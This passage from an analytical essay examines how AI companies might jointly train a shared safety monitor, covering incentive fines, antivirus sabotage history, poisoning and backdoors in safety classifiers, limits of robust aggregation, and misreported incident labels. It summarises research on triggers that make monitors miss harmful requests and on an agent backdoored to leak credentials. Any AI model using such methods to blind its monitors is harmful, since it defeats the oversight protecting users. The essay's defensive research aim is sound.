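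The fine can also reward a majority that is wrong. If A, B and C all send a value that is 4 too high, while D and E send the correct value, the average is 2.4 too high. With $C = 0.1$, D and E each pay 0.24, and the other three each receive 0.16. The three might be colluding, a danger that Dorner and colleagues mention, or they might have made the same honest mistake in their labels.

*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) shows that companies can have a reason to exaggerate their updates even when they only want the best model for their own data and have no wish to harm anyone. In one example, four participants jointly choose a number. The first wants it to be 0 and the third wants it to be 2. Honest training gives 1.25, but if the first participant triples its updates, the result falls to about 0.94. This lowers the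 first participant's loss by 0.68 and raises the third's by 1.70. An operator might therefore see distorted updates from a company that only wants the monitor to suit its customers.

To discourage exaggeration, Chakarov and colleagues charge each company based on how the size of its update compares with the average size of the others' updates. A company whose update points in an unusual direction pays nothing extra if the update is normal in size. The table compares this rule with the fine on distance, using $C = 0.1$ for both. There are two parameters, and companies A, B, C and E all send an update that raises the first by 4.

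| D's update | Payment based on distance | Payment based on size |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the first parameter by 4, like the others | 0 | 0 |
| Raises the second parameter by 4 | 1.92 | 0 |
| Raises the second parameter by 8 | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| Lowers the first parameter by 4 | 3.84 | 0 |

In the second row, the rule based on size spares D when it has learned something different from the others. But a new threat may well produce a large update, because the existing monitor performs badly on it, and D then pays the same under either rule, as in the third row. In the last row, which could be sabotage, D sends an update of normal size that undoes part of what the monitor has learned from the other companies' data, and D pays nothing for it under the rule based on size. Chakarov and colleagues extend their guarantee to updates that change direction, but only to those that still contain the honest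 update in full.

The experiments used three participants, one of which exaggerated. Exaggerating helped that participant when the three trained models to recognise handwriting and to predict the next character in Shakespeare, but the payments removed the gain. When the task was judging tweets, exaggerating barely helped, even without payments. In theory, the most an honest participant might have to pay rises as the participants' data become more different and falls as the number of participants grows, so five companies with very different customers are a difficult case for this rule too.

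Neither formula distinguishes a discovery from a lie, because the difference is in the examples behind the update. D could solve the problem by showing the operator some of its evidence, such as logs of the new attack with customers' details removed. The other companies could then test the attack on their own systems, and the operator could cancel D's fine if the attack proved real.

### Whether companies gain from a rival's failure

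Dorner and colleagues assume that companies benefit from their rivals' errors. Chakarov and colleagues' framework also allows for companies that benefit when others do well. Which assumption fits AI companies depends on how customers and governments react to a failure.

Suppose a serious failure at B drives away 100,000 customers. Half of them stop using AI, and the rest divide equally among the other four companies, so A gains 12,500. If A has 1,000,000 customers and the failure makes 2% of them lose trust in AI and leave, A loses 20,000 and ends up with 7,500 fewer customers than before. A would gain overall only if fewer than 1.25% of its own customers left.

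A purely commercial saboteur would probably do better to make B's monitor cause false alarms than misses. If the monitor starts blocking ordinary chemistry homework, B's customers will be annoyed with B and may switch. But if it misses a request that helps someone carry out a terrorist attack, governments may impose new rules on every AI company, including the saboteur. The known attacks on antivirus companies caused false alarms.

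### How antivirus companies came to copy each other

VirusTotal is a website that runs many companies' antivirus scanners on any file a user uploads. It started in 2004 and now belongs to Google. According to VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016), antivirus companies received new malware samples in exchange for taking part. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google shakes up antivirus industry*, by 2016 the site was receiving about 1.2 million files a day and checking them with about 60 scanners. Companies could see which files their rivals had flagged, and some began to flag the same files.

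Product reviews encouraged this copying. Kaspersky Lab's *On the way to better testing* explains that magazines tested scanners on huge collections of files, most of which nobody had checked individually. Testers often treated a file as malicious because several scanners flagged it, so a scanner could lose points for correctly not flagging a harmless file. AI companies could face the same pressure to copy if outsiders judged their monitors on test sets labelled by other monitors.

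A German computer magazine demonstrated the problem by asking Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, to flag a harmless file as malicious and then uploading the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it. Kaspersky Lab repeated the test on a larger scale and presented the results to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. It created 20 harmless files, flagged ten of them as malicious and uploaded all 20 over several days. After ten days, other companies were flagging all ten of those files, and as many as 14 companies were involved. Kaspersky Lab acknowledged that some of them might have flagged files because their own rules were overcautious. It didn't report how many companies flagged the ten files it had left alone, which would have helped to show how much of the flagging was copied.

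*Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), from ESET, a competitor whose scanner had not flagged the files, argues that the test exaggerated the problem. Several companies flagged only one or two files, and at least one marked them as suspicious rather than malicious. ESET also mentions a report that at least two scanners later flagged a trivial program built with the same software tools as the test files, and suggests that the fake detections may have led scanners to distrust anything built with those tools. If so, a few false labels affected far more than the files that carried them, and the same could happen with a trained monitor.

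The two companies soon settled their main differences. In Kaspersky Lab's *Cascading false positives*, researchers from both agree that one company's false detections can spread to another.

Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, ran a similar test without labelling anything falsely. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that it had sent slightly modified harmless files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged the files, and a week later half of all products flagged them, although Dr.Web itself never did. If Sharov's account is accurate, false detections could spread without anyone deliberately mislabelling a file.

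### Attacks by an unknown culprit

*Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) describes the best-documented attack, which affected Microsoft. On 6 March 2013, somebody sent the company hundreds of harmless files altered to contain fragments of code that Microsoft and other companies used to recognise malware. Microsoft's automated system classified the files as malicious and, the next day, wrongly flagged three legitimate programs that resembled them, including an installer for a Brother printer. The mistakes affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft took up to eight hours to correct them.

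Dennis Batchelder, who led Microsoft's antimalware research, later told Reuters that his team had found thousands of altered files. He told his staff not to look for the culprit because he thought fixing an industry that relied on trust mattered more. The antivirus company AVG described waves of bad samples arriving about four times a year for roughly four years, until early 2013. Avast, another antivirus company, found altered network drivers in several language versions.

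Kaspersky Lab says it was a victim too. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, its co-founder Eugene Kaspersky (2015) writes that the company wrongly flagged the gaming service Steam and two other programs in November 2012. For months beforehand, it had received copies of these programs with malicious code added, some of them through VirusTotal. Its system stored the copies as malware, and the false alarms began when the real programs' owners released updates that resembled the copies. A company that tested new detections only against existing legitimate software might have missed the problem, because the updates didn't exist yet.

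Kaspersky Lab (2015) says that leading antivirus companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the attacks. According to Eugene Kaspersky, they considered whether another antivirus company was responsible or whether a powerful attacker was learning how to get malware past the scanners. They did not reach a conclusion.

### The accusations against Kaspersky Lab

In August 2015 Reuters reported allegations by two anonymous former employees that Kaspersky Lab had secretly tricked its rivals into flagging harmless files. They said the campaign lasted more than ten years, peaked between 2009 and 2013, and targeted companies including Microsoft, AVG and Avast. According to them, Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks himself, partly to punish smaller companies for copying his software and partly to gain market share. They described researchers spending weeks or months working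 out how rivals' scanners worked, then adding malicious code to common programs and sending the altered files anonymously to VirusTotal.

A second Reuters report, carried in The Moscow Times as *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to 'Rub Out' Rival, E-mail Shows*, quotes 2009 emails attributed to Eugene Kaspersky. The emails include a proposal to use false detections against AVG and a claim that Kaspersky Lab had successfully used the same trick on a competitor in China in 2002 and 2003. An anonymous expert who had worked with both Kaspersky Lab and the competitor, Jiangmin, said that Kaspersky Lab had faked detections because Jiangmin was copying its detections, and that customers then moved to Kaspersky Lab. Nobody knows how much business it gained, if any.

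Kaspersky Lab denied ever running a secret campaign against competitors. It said that the 2010 test was a one-off experiment with harmless files and that the emails might not be genuine. It also told Reuters that it didn't believe any antivirus company had carried out the attacks, because such attacks would have damaged the whole industry. Sharov, who competed with Kaspersky Lab in Russia, also doubted that it had deliberately attacked anyone and blamed companies that didn't analyse files for themselves.

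The attacks on Microsoft are well documented, but the case against Kaspersky Lab rests on anonymous sources and disputed emails. Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the attack that affected printer software. If genuine, the emails show that the head of a major security company considered sabotage a reasonable response to competition, but they don't show that the company attacked AVG. The company's denial isn't strong evidence of innocence, since a guilty company would also deny it. Damage to the whole industry makes sabotage less attractive, but someone who expects to gain more than they lose may still attempt it.

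Even so, free-riding could plausibly lead to sabotage in the way alleged. A company that resents rivals for copying its work can plant mistakes that hurt only those who copy. Because it knows which of its detections are fake, it can protect its own customers, much as E subtracts its own noise. Companies that check what they receive are much harder to harm this way.

Reuters reported in 2015 that antivirus companies had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict and were spending more on preventing false alarms. AVG said that the bad samples stopped after it introduced special filters and improved its scanner. Dorner and colleagues' game would predict this caution, since companies that expect bad data give more weight to their own. The caution also reduces the savings from sharing. At one minute per file, checking VirusTotal's 1.2 million daily files by hand would take 2,500 people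 working eight hours each. Companies have to automate most of the work, and attackers can study the automated checks.

### VirusTotal's 2016 rules

On 4 May 2016 VirusTotal changed its terms to require companies that made scanners to add them to its public site if they wanted to receive other companies' verdicts through its data service. Before that, they could pay for access without contributing. New scanners also needed certification or independent reviews that followed the practices of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization. VirusTotal repeated its existing rule that antivirus companies should not copy one another's detections without checking them, and said it would cut off users who broke the rules and didn't correct their behaviour.

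The new requirements dealt mainly with free-riding, and established companies welcomed them. SecurityWeek's *VirusTotal Policy Change Rocks Anti-Malware Industry* quotes Trend Micro's complaint that more and more companies were benefiting from the data without contributing much. Newer companies suspected a different motive. SentinelOne's chief executive wrote that many people believed older companies had organised the change because they felt threatened. The article notes that the standards organisation consisted almost entirely of antivirus companies and testers, and expects the requirements to shut out most of the newcomers. Aidan Gomez's "cartel" complaint about the dominant US AI laboratories reflects the same suspicion. In a later post, VirusTotal says it still has a strict policy for scanning companies but has built an integration with CrowdStrike, one of the newcomers that critics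 had accused of free-riding.

Palo Alto Networks, another of the accused companies, said the change didn't affect its products. It still received the files from VirusTotal and didn't rely on other companies' verdicts to decide which were malicious. AI companies could share examples in the same way and leave each recipient to label them. A false label from one company would then not affect the others, though each would have to pay for its own labelling and a saboteur could still supply misleading examples. Federated learning doesn't offer this protection, because the companies never see the examples behind one another's updates.

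## Poisoned data and updates, and how an operator defends against them

An operator has to protect the shared monitor from bad contributions, whether a competitor sends them on purpose or an outsider plants them in an honest company's records.

### Corrupted data and corrupted updates

Poisoned data are training examples with false labels or misleading content. Anyone who can get text into a company's training records can supply them, including an ordinary user of its chatbot, and the company may train on them without knowing. An attacker needs control of the training process to poison an update, so the attacker is usually the company or someone who has broken into its systems.

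An attacker can do more damage by controlling how its copy of the model is trained as well as corrupting the data. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, simulated ten participants training a chat model together. When one participant used corrupted data, the model wrongly refused 59% of requests on harmless topics that the researchers had chosen. When that participant also altered how its copy learned, the model refused 66% of those requests. The model refused fewer than 10% of requests on other topics.

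If companies A to E pool their raw data, an attacker can corrupt only that data. Federated learning also exposes the operator to corrupted model updates.

### Errors everywhere and errors on chosen inputs

Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted varying shares of the text used to train language models, then measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed

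$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the corrupted share, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. A monitor with this problem would probably miss more harmful conversations and flag more harmless ones at all five companies, and an ordinary test would reveal it.

Other poisoning causes errors only on inputs the attacker chooses. These might be texts about a particular subject, or texts containing a trigger, which is a word or other feature that can be added to any text. Researchers call an error that appears only with a trigger a backdoor. In a monitor, a backdoor could hide the attacker's misuse, while an error tied to a subject could cause false alarms on a rival's ordinary traffic.

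### Poisoned safety classifiers

Attackers can cause both kinds of targeted error in safety classifiers. Some companies, including Anthropic, update their monitors quickly by having a language model write variations on each new jailbreak and retraining on the results. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, tested whether an outsider who can only submit jailbreaks could corrupt this process. They retrained Llama Guard 4, an open safety classifier from Meta, on 6,000 examples, of which at most 1% were poisoned. Eighteen submissions were enough, because the language model turned each one into about three training examples.

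One poisoned classifier flagged 98% of harmless questions about professional law. Another flagged at least 95% of harmless queries that mentioned ChatGPT, but no more than 19% of those that mentioned a competing assistant. If a shared monitor had the second fault, the company whose product the attacker named would probably suffer most, because its users are likely to mention that product more often.

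The researchers also poisoned a classifier so that it missed 87% of harmful requests that referred to a particular fictional world, compared with 6% for an unpoisoned classifier. With a different trigger, the miss rate reached 96%.

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of the training data for a smaller safety classifier. Its miss rate on harmful inputs containing the trigger rose from 45% to 83%. The classifier already missed many of these inputs before it was poisoned, so the attack accounts for only part of the 83%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 93%, so an operator that checked only that measure would not have detected the poisoning.

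### Why a larger pool may not dilute the poison

Honest data from four companies usually won't prevent a few bad examples from the fifth from planting a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on language models of four sizes, trained from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were too few. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

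The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs varies with the behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to leak its user's credentials once the date reached a chosen year. Across 161 training runs, the agent never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. The backdoor became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Clean data helped the attacker hide the backdoor, because agents trained on more poisoned than clean examples often leaked credentials before the chosen year too.

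Given these results, an operator checking pooled data should sample each company's examples separately. Suppose 250 of E's 50,000 examples are poisoned, in a pool of 1,000,000. If staff read 1,000 examples drawn at random from the pool, they have a 22% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. If they draw 1,000 from E's data alone, they will see about five, though they still have to recognise them as poisoned.

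Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small network learned to read handwritten digits from data that included 500 poisoned images, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". The network then misread 9.8% of other digits with the patch as sevens. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images without the patch raised the figure to 60.5%.

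Their explanation is that the poisoned images alone don't show whether the patch or the digit goes with the false label. Adding correctly labelled images of the same digits without the patch shows that the false label goes with the patch. The researchers found similar effects in language models.

An operator could therefore train a trial monitor on E's data, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by adding clean data from A through D. It also needs to test the monitor trained on the combined data. A larger pool does protect against general degradation, which in Halder and colleagues' experiments depended on the share of data that was corrupted.

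### The median, the trimmed mean and distance-based selection

In federated learning the operator has no examples to sample, so it relies more on robust aggregation. Suppose the five companies send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 9 for one parameter. With equal weights, their mean is 2.64, more than twice what any of the first four sent. Three common aggregation rules limit the effect of the 9.

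- The median is the middle value, 1.1.
- The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Here that also gives 1.1.
- Distance-based selection compares whole updates and keeps those closest to the others. The best-known version, Krum, adds up each update's squared distances to its nearest neighbours and selects the update with the lowest total. Using two neighbours and this single parameter, 1.0 and 1.1 tie at 0.02, while 9 scores about 123. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates instead of selecting one.

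Now suppose the 9 comes from company D, which is honest and is the only company to have seen a new threat. All three rules throw away D's update, the most valuable one, so the monitor learns almost nothing about the threat. Under Dorner and colleagues' fines, D would pay for sending an unusual update, but the update would still count.

The rules also require the operator to compare individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation hides. They usually give every company equal weight, so A, with 400,000 examples, has no more influence than E, with 50,000. If the operator instead weights companies by their number of examples, A and C together hold 55% of the weight and can control a weighted median.

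### Why small groups are hard to protect

One malicious member makes up 1% of a group of 100 companies but 20% of a group of five, where two that collude make up 40%. The table shows what happens as more of the five companies send a false value of 9.

| Values sent | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 9 | 2.64 | 1.10 | 1.1 |
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 9, 9 | 4.20 | 3.70 | 1.1 |
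| 0.9, 1.0, 9, 9, 9 | 5.78 | 6.33 | 9 |

With five companies, trimming the highest and lowest values fails if two companies collude, and trimming two values from each end leaves only the median. Krum's mathematical guarantee requires more than $2f + 2$ participants when $f$ of them are malicious, so it needs at least five companies to cover one attacker and seven to cover two.

In the table, two colluders barely move the median because the honest companies sent nearly equal values. Two colluders can always push the median to the highest or lowest honest value. If the three honest companies sent 0, 1 and 4, the colluders could move the median from 1 to 4 by sending large values.

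No rule can guarantee a good result once half the participants are malicious. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) proves that the limit is lower when honest participants have different data. If $f$ of $n$ participants are malicious, a guarantee is possible only when

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

Each participant's data pull the model's parameters in some direction, and $B$ measures how quickly the honest participants' disagreement grows as their average pull gets stronger. If $B$ is zero, the limit on the attackers' share of participants is one half. With five companies, $B^2$ must be below 3 if one is an attacker and below 0.5 if two are. $B$ is unknown for AI companies, but $B^2$ could easily exceed 0.5 if their customers are very different. Some error is unavoidable even when $B^2$ is low enough.

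### How the rules performed against malicious participants

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated ten participants fine-tuning a chat model on 500 examples each. In each of 100 rounds, three randomly chosen participants sent updates. Between 20% and 50% of the participants trained on harmful answers. The researchers then sent the finished model harmful requests and had another model judge whether its answers were safe.

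With plain averaging, 76% of the answers were safe when no participants were malicious, but 21% were safe when 20% of participants were malicious. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness didn't fall, so that test would not have revealed the drop in safety. The table shows the results for different combining rules when 30% of the participants were malicious.

| Combining rule | Safe answers |
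|---|---|
| Plain average | 15% |
| Trimmed mean | 11% |
| Multi-Krum | 21% |
| Best version of the researchers' filter | 77% |

The filter is a small classifier that estimates how likely each update is to be malicious. The operator gives suspicious updates less weight. The filter worked about as well when half the participants were malicious, because it scores each update using what it has learned about malicious ones and doesn't depend on most participants being honest.

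Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter has limits. Participants must start from the same random values that the researchers used to train the filter, and a filter built for one base model may work poorly on another. Its accuracy also falls as the shared model changes during training. Five companies under contract could agree on a base model and starting values. The best version of the filter handles the changes during training, but each participant has to train a second set of parameters just for the check.

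A more serious concern is that the filter learned from the same kinds of malicious data it later had to catch. Al Mamun and colleagues tested a different classifier, which looks for poisoning in a model's parameters. They trained it on examples of their own attack that targeted other topics, yet it classified all ten of their poisoned models as clean.

Their attack also got past robust aggregation. When two of the ten participants were malicious, the shared model refused 95% of requests on the chosen topic if those two corrupted their data, and 98% if they corrupted their updates. Multi-Krum reduced these figures only to 92% and 96%, and three other defences did little better. The poisoned updates were closer to the previous version of the shared model than the honest ones were, so a rule that rejects outliers would be more likely to reject honest participants.

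### What carries over from chat models to monitors

Tao's and Al Mamun's teams both trained chat models. The poisoned safety classifiers from Huang's and Tong's teams show that hidden errors can occur in monitors too, but each team trained on a single collection of data. None of the four teams tested a monitor trained by federated learning with a malicious participant, so the percentages above are a poor guide to what would happen to one.

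Al Mamun and colleagues think their attack is hard to detect because a chat model already refuses some requests, and extending refusals to another topic takes a smaller change than teaching the model to say something new. A monitor already outputs both "harmful" and "harmless", so an attacker might need only a small change to cause false alarms or misses. If so, poisoned updates to a monitor could be at least as hard to detect as their attack.

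Monitors are easier to test than chatbots, though, because an operator can compare a monitor's score with a known label, while a person or another model has to judge a chatbot's answers.

### Trusted test data

The operator can keep a set of examples that independent experts have labelled and no contributor has seen. Testing the monitor on this set would catch general degradation and many targeted false alarms. For example, the set could include, for each company, 200 harmless queries that name its product. If the monitor flagged 190 of those naming B's product and hardly any of the others, the operator would know something was wrong. The set should also cover different subjects and formats, since Huang and colleagues also caused false alarms on particular formats, such as multiple-choice questions.

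Trusted data could also give the operator a reason to accept D's unusual update. If D's evidence of the new threat holds up, the operator can test whether the monitor detects the threat better with the update and does no worse at anything else.

Backdoors that cause misses are much harder to find, because the operator doesn't know which trigger to test. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 poisoned models, some of which labelled harmful prompts as safe when a trigger was present. They then tried to find the triggers with full access to each model and knowledge of the kind of error to look for, but without the training data. Three automated search methods never found the trigger. Testing about 24,000 candidate words and phrases found it wherever the backdoor worked well, but only because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, and an operator couldn't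 be sure that their own list included it.

An operator may be able to weaken a backdoor without finding it. Tong and colleagues averaged the parameters of two poisoned models that scored other models' answers, and the trigger's success rate fell from 94% to zero. They didn't try this on their safety classifier. Federated averaging also combines parameters, but a malicious participant can restore the backdoor in every round, and Al Mamun and colleagues' attack survived 30 rounds.

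### Signed data histories

A digital signature can prove which company supplied an example and that nobody has altered it since. A history of signed records can also show whether the example came from a customer, a member of staff or a language model. Such a history would have helped in Huang and colleagues' scenario, where a few outside submissions produced many training examples. Once the operator found one bad submission, it could have removed everything derived from it. It could also have limited how much training data came from a single user.

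A company can sign data that it has labeled falsely. In federated learning, a signature on an update proves who sent it but doesn't verify the data used to produce it. Signatures are therefore more useful for tracing bad data to the company that sent it than for keeping that data out.

An operator can screen the content of submissions before training. Huang and colleagues had a language model check each submitted jailbreak. The model missed 10% of the poisoned ones and wrongly rejected about 4% of the clean ones. They also replaced the model that wrote the variations with one built to ignore hidden instructions, which cut false alarms on law questions from 98% to zero. They warn that their attack used fixed wording and that a more adaptable attacker would probably do better.

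### Staged release and rollback

Before a new version of the monitor can block anything, each company can run it silently on a small part of its traffic. Suppose B tries it on 10,000 conversations, 100 of which mention B's product. At the normal false alarm rate of 0.1%, B expects about 10 false alarms. If the new version flags 95% of the conversations that mention the product, B will see about 105 and can reject the version before any customer notices.

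B can also look for new misses by running the old and new versions side by side and reviewing conversations that only the old one flags. This works only if the old version doesn't have the same backdoor and somebody uses the trigger during the trial, and an attacker can wait until the full release to use it. Pallakonda and colleagues' agent almost never leaked credentials before the chosen year, so a trial that ended before then would probably have found nothing.

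If a fault gets through, the companies need a tested earlier version they can return to at once. They could then probably recover faster than Microsoft did from its false detections in 2013. The operator also has to find and remove the poisoned data, or the next round of training may bring the fault back.

More training on clean data isn't a reliable substitute. Souly and colleagues found that it weakened backdoors slowly and unevenly. After Al Mamun and colleagues trained a poisoned model further on 1,000 clean examples, it still refused 19% to 27% of requests on the chosen topics, down from about 90%.

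Rolling back also removes whatever the monitor has learned since the earlier version, including how to recognise new jailbreaks. Testing and staged release delay updates, so attackers can keep using a new jailbreak while the companies wait. Huang and colleagues argue that a monitor can't adapt quickly, generalise well and resist poisoned data all at once. The operator can reduce the harm from delays by sending each new jailbreak to the companies straight away, so that they can check it and block it with a temporary rule of their own while the retrained monitor is being tested.

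## Selective reporting: withheld incidents and altered labels

An operator tests its monitor against labels that come mostly from the contributors. Even a company that wants a good monitor may report its own cases selectively.

### Why a company that wants a good monitor hides cases

Suppose company C's agents break into customers' servers 12 times in a year. If C reports the break-ins, rivals can mention them to C's customers, a regulator may investigate, and a customer who sues may demand the reports as evidence. C would face these consequences alone. If C doesn't report them, the monitor becomes slightly worse at recognising such break-ins, but all five companies share that loss.

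C may also have a reason to alter labels when nothing has gone wrong. If many of its customers test networks for a living, a monitor that treats network testing as harmful will block C's product more often than its rivals'. C shifts the monitor's standard in its favour by labelling network-testing requests harmless.

Credit card companies have withheld data that could help their competitors, even though it wasn't embarrassing. US lenders send records of their customers' accounts to credit reporting agencies, which sell them to other lenders. Sharing is voluntary, and a lender can buy records without supplying any. In 2013 the agencies began using records of what cardholders paid each month to work out who spends heavily and who carries debt. *Unraveling Information Sharing in Consumer Credit Markets* (Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad, 2025) found that the share of card accounts with this payment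 information fell by 53 percentage points between 2013 and 2022, while the share rose for car loans and mortgages. The lenders that stopped sharing had the customers most worth poaching, who spent 31% more on average than customers of lenders that continued.

*Why the largest credit card companies are suppressing actual payment data*, from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), reports that a few lenders said they had seen others stop sharing this data and didn't want to be at a disadvantage. When one company withholds data, others may therefore follow. AI companies might also withhold data if rivals learned to identify their best customers from pooled conversations.

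A company can also file a report but leave out useful details. The Record's *Senator launches inquiry into tech giants CSAM* describes a US Senate inquiry into eight companies, including Meta, Amazon AI Services and X.AI. The companies submitted more than 17 million reports of suspected child exploitation in 2025, but allegedly omitted important information such as location data. The allegation doesn't show that they withheld it deliberately, since they may have been careless or may not have had it.

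### How Argentine banks changed ratings before rivals saw them

A government can make sharing compulsory. Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad found that after the US Federal Trade Commission required lenders to share credit card limits, borrowers whose limits showed them to be low-risk took out more cards with other lenders. But a credit limit is a fact, and a company required to share its opinions can change them before sharing them.

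*Information Sharing and Rating Manipulation* (Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess, 2016) presents evidence that banks in Argentina did this. Every bank had to rate each of its borrowers for the central bank, from 1 (best) to 5. Missed payments largely determined the ratings from 3 to 5, but banks chose between 1 and 2 using their own judgement. The choice was informative, because 3.6% of borrowers rated 1 defaulted within six months, compared with 21% of those rated 2.

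Until 1998 the central bank showed other lenders ratings only for borrowers who owed at least $200,000 or were in default. In April 1998 it announced that it would also disclose the ratings of about 540,000 smaller borrowers, and it did so in July. The delay let the researchers separate manipulation from learning.

- From January to March, banks expected their ratings of smaller borrowers to stay private, so they had no reason to mislead rivals.
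- From April to June, they knew that rivals would soon see these ratings, but they couldn't yet see their rivals' ratings.
- From July, they could see each other's ratings, and might change their own because they had learned something.

A bank that changed a rating between April and June couldn't have been learning from its rivals' ratings, but it might have been responding to bad economic news. To test this, the researchers compared borrowers who owed $150,000 to $200,000 with those who owed $200,000 to $250,000, whose ratings were already public. Bad news should have affected both groups about equally.

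Banks downgraded some of their best customers. Among borrowers with a rating of 1 and a single lender, the chance of a downgrade to 2 in a given month had been about 1.1%. Between April and June, that chance rose by 2.6 percentage points more for the smaller borrowers than for the comparison group. Local banks accounted for the whole difference. They often know things about small firms that larger banks don't, and a rival that sees a rating of 1 can offer the firm a cheaper loan. Downgrades were more common among small firms and in areas where competition between banks was stronger.

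Banks did the opposite for weaker borrowers with several lenders. The chance of an upgrade from 2 to 1, normally about 16%, rose by 8.9 percentage points relative to the comparison group, or by 15 points after the researchers adjusted for lasting differences between borrowers. Local banks were no more likely to do this than other banks. The likely motive is fear of a run, in which other lenders see a poor rating and withdraw their loans, leaving the firm unable to repay anyone. Banks did not upgrade similar borrowers who had only one lender and so faced no such danger.

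Giannetti and colleagues inferred these motives from the pattern of changes. The ratings became worse at predicting defaults, whereas they should have become better if banks were simply updating old ratings before publishing them. Relative to the comparison group, single-lender borrowers rated 2 were 27 points more likely to default within six months before the announcement than after it, which suggests that sound firms had since been given that rating. The downgrades also seem to have deterred other lenders, since firms that lost their top rating gained fewer new lenders than firms that kept it.

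The sample was small, as only about 134 of the smaller borrowers had a single lender. In the simplest comparison, 3.5% of them, or about five firms, moved from 1 to 2, against 0.25% of the larger borrowers. The result persisted when the researchers changed the range of debts and disappeared when they tested false thresholds. Manipulation is therefore the best explanation, but its exact size is uncertain.

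### What carries over to safety labels

A severity score for an AI incident depends on judgement, as does the choice between 1 and 2. The commands an agent ran are harder to misreport, like missed payments. An operator should therefore expect more misreporting in labels and severity scores than in logs. It could ask for labels that companies made before they agreed to pool their data, and check whether similar cases received milder labels afterwards.

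Argentine banks downgraded good customers to keep them, while an AI company would mostly want to hide its own failures. The banks' upgrades are a closer parallel, because they made a problem look smaller to prevent a damaging reaction. Another difference is that rival banks saw every rating, whereas companies A to E would see only the finished monitor if the operator kept their records secret. Secrecy would reduce the incentive to mislead rivals, but not the incentive to mislead regulators or courts that could obtain the records.

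Researchers could check the banks' ratings against later defaults, but a conversation that C labels harmless may never have a visible outcome, so altered safety labels could be harder to detect.

### How 500 wrong labels disappear from the test results

Suppose each of the five companies holds 1,000 harmful cases. In 500 of company C's cases, an agent uses a password it found without permission, and C labels all 500 harmless. The other four companies together hold 20 such cases and label them correctly. Only 20 of the 520 cases, or about 4%, are then labelled harmful, so the monitor will probably learn to let such cases through.

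The pool still has correct labels for 4,500 of the 5,000 harmful cases. If the monitor catches 95% of these and none of C's 500, it catches 4,275, so its true detection rate is 85.5%. Its miss rate is 14.5%, nearly three times the apparent 5%. A test set drawn from the same pool contains the same wrong labels, so the measured detection rate is still 95%, and each of C's cases that the monitor misses is scored as correct.

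A better monitor could look worse on the test. Suppose each company also supplies 20,000 harmless cases, and the monitor wrongly flags 100 of the 100,000, a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If a new version also caught C's 500 cases, they would be counted as false alarms and the measured rate would rise to about 0.6%, which might lead the operator to reject the new version.

C would do less damage by withholding the cases.

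| What C does with its 500 cases | Cases of this type in the pool | Share labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Labels them correctly | 520 | 100% |
| Withholds them | 20 | 100% |
| Labels them harmless | 520 | 4% |

With only 20 examples, the monitor might learn to recognise some of these cases, because no false labels would contradict them. An operator could therefore let companies mark a case "undecided" and leave it out of training, so that those reluctant to call it harmful don't have to call it harmless. Either way, a test set labelled by independent experts would reveal the gap, but only if the experts thought to include this type of case.

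### Telling shading from honest disagreement

C might sincerely believe that its 500 cases are harmless, perhaps because its customers gave their agents broad permission. Professionals often disagree even when they are given the same rules and have nothing to gain. *Findings from healthcare-associated infections data validation attestation in California general acute-care hospitals* (Barahmani, Parriott and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that asked hospitals to apply standard reporting rules to three invented cases. Of the 345 hospitals that replied, only 49.6% answered all three correctly.

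The operator could use a blind test to distinguish a difference in policy from shading. It would mix cases from C and its rivals, remove the company names, and ask C's staff to label them again. If they labelled the password cases harmless whichever company they came from, C would probably have a different policy. If they now labelled C's own cases harmful, the original labels would look like shading. The test would fail if staff recognised their own company's logs.

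A company doesn't deserve a penalty if its labels differ because it follows a different policy. The operator could record each company's policy alongside its labels, or give each company its own final part of the model, as the drug companies in MELLODDY did. If a company alters labels deliberately, the operator needs a remedy that makes dishonesty harder or less rewarding.

### Common definitions

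The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies interpret vague incident definitions differently, and that overly broad ones produce so many reports that serious incidents get lost. A rule such as "an agent used a password that nobody gave it" is easier to apply than "serious unauthorised access".

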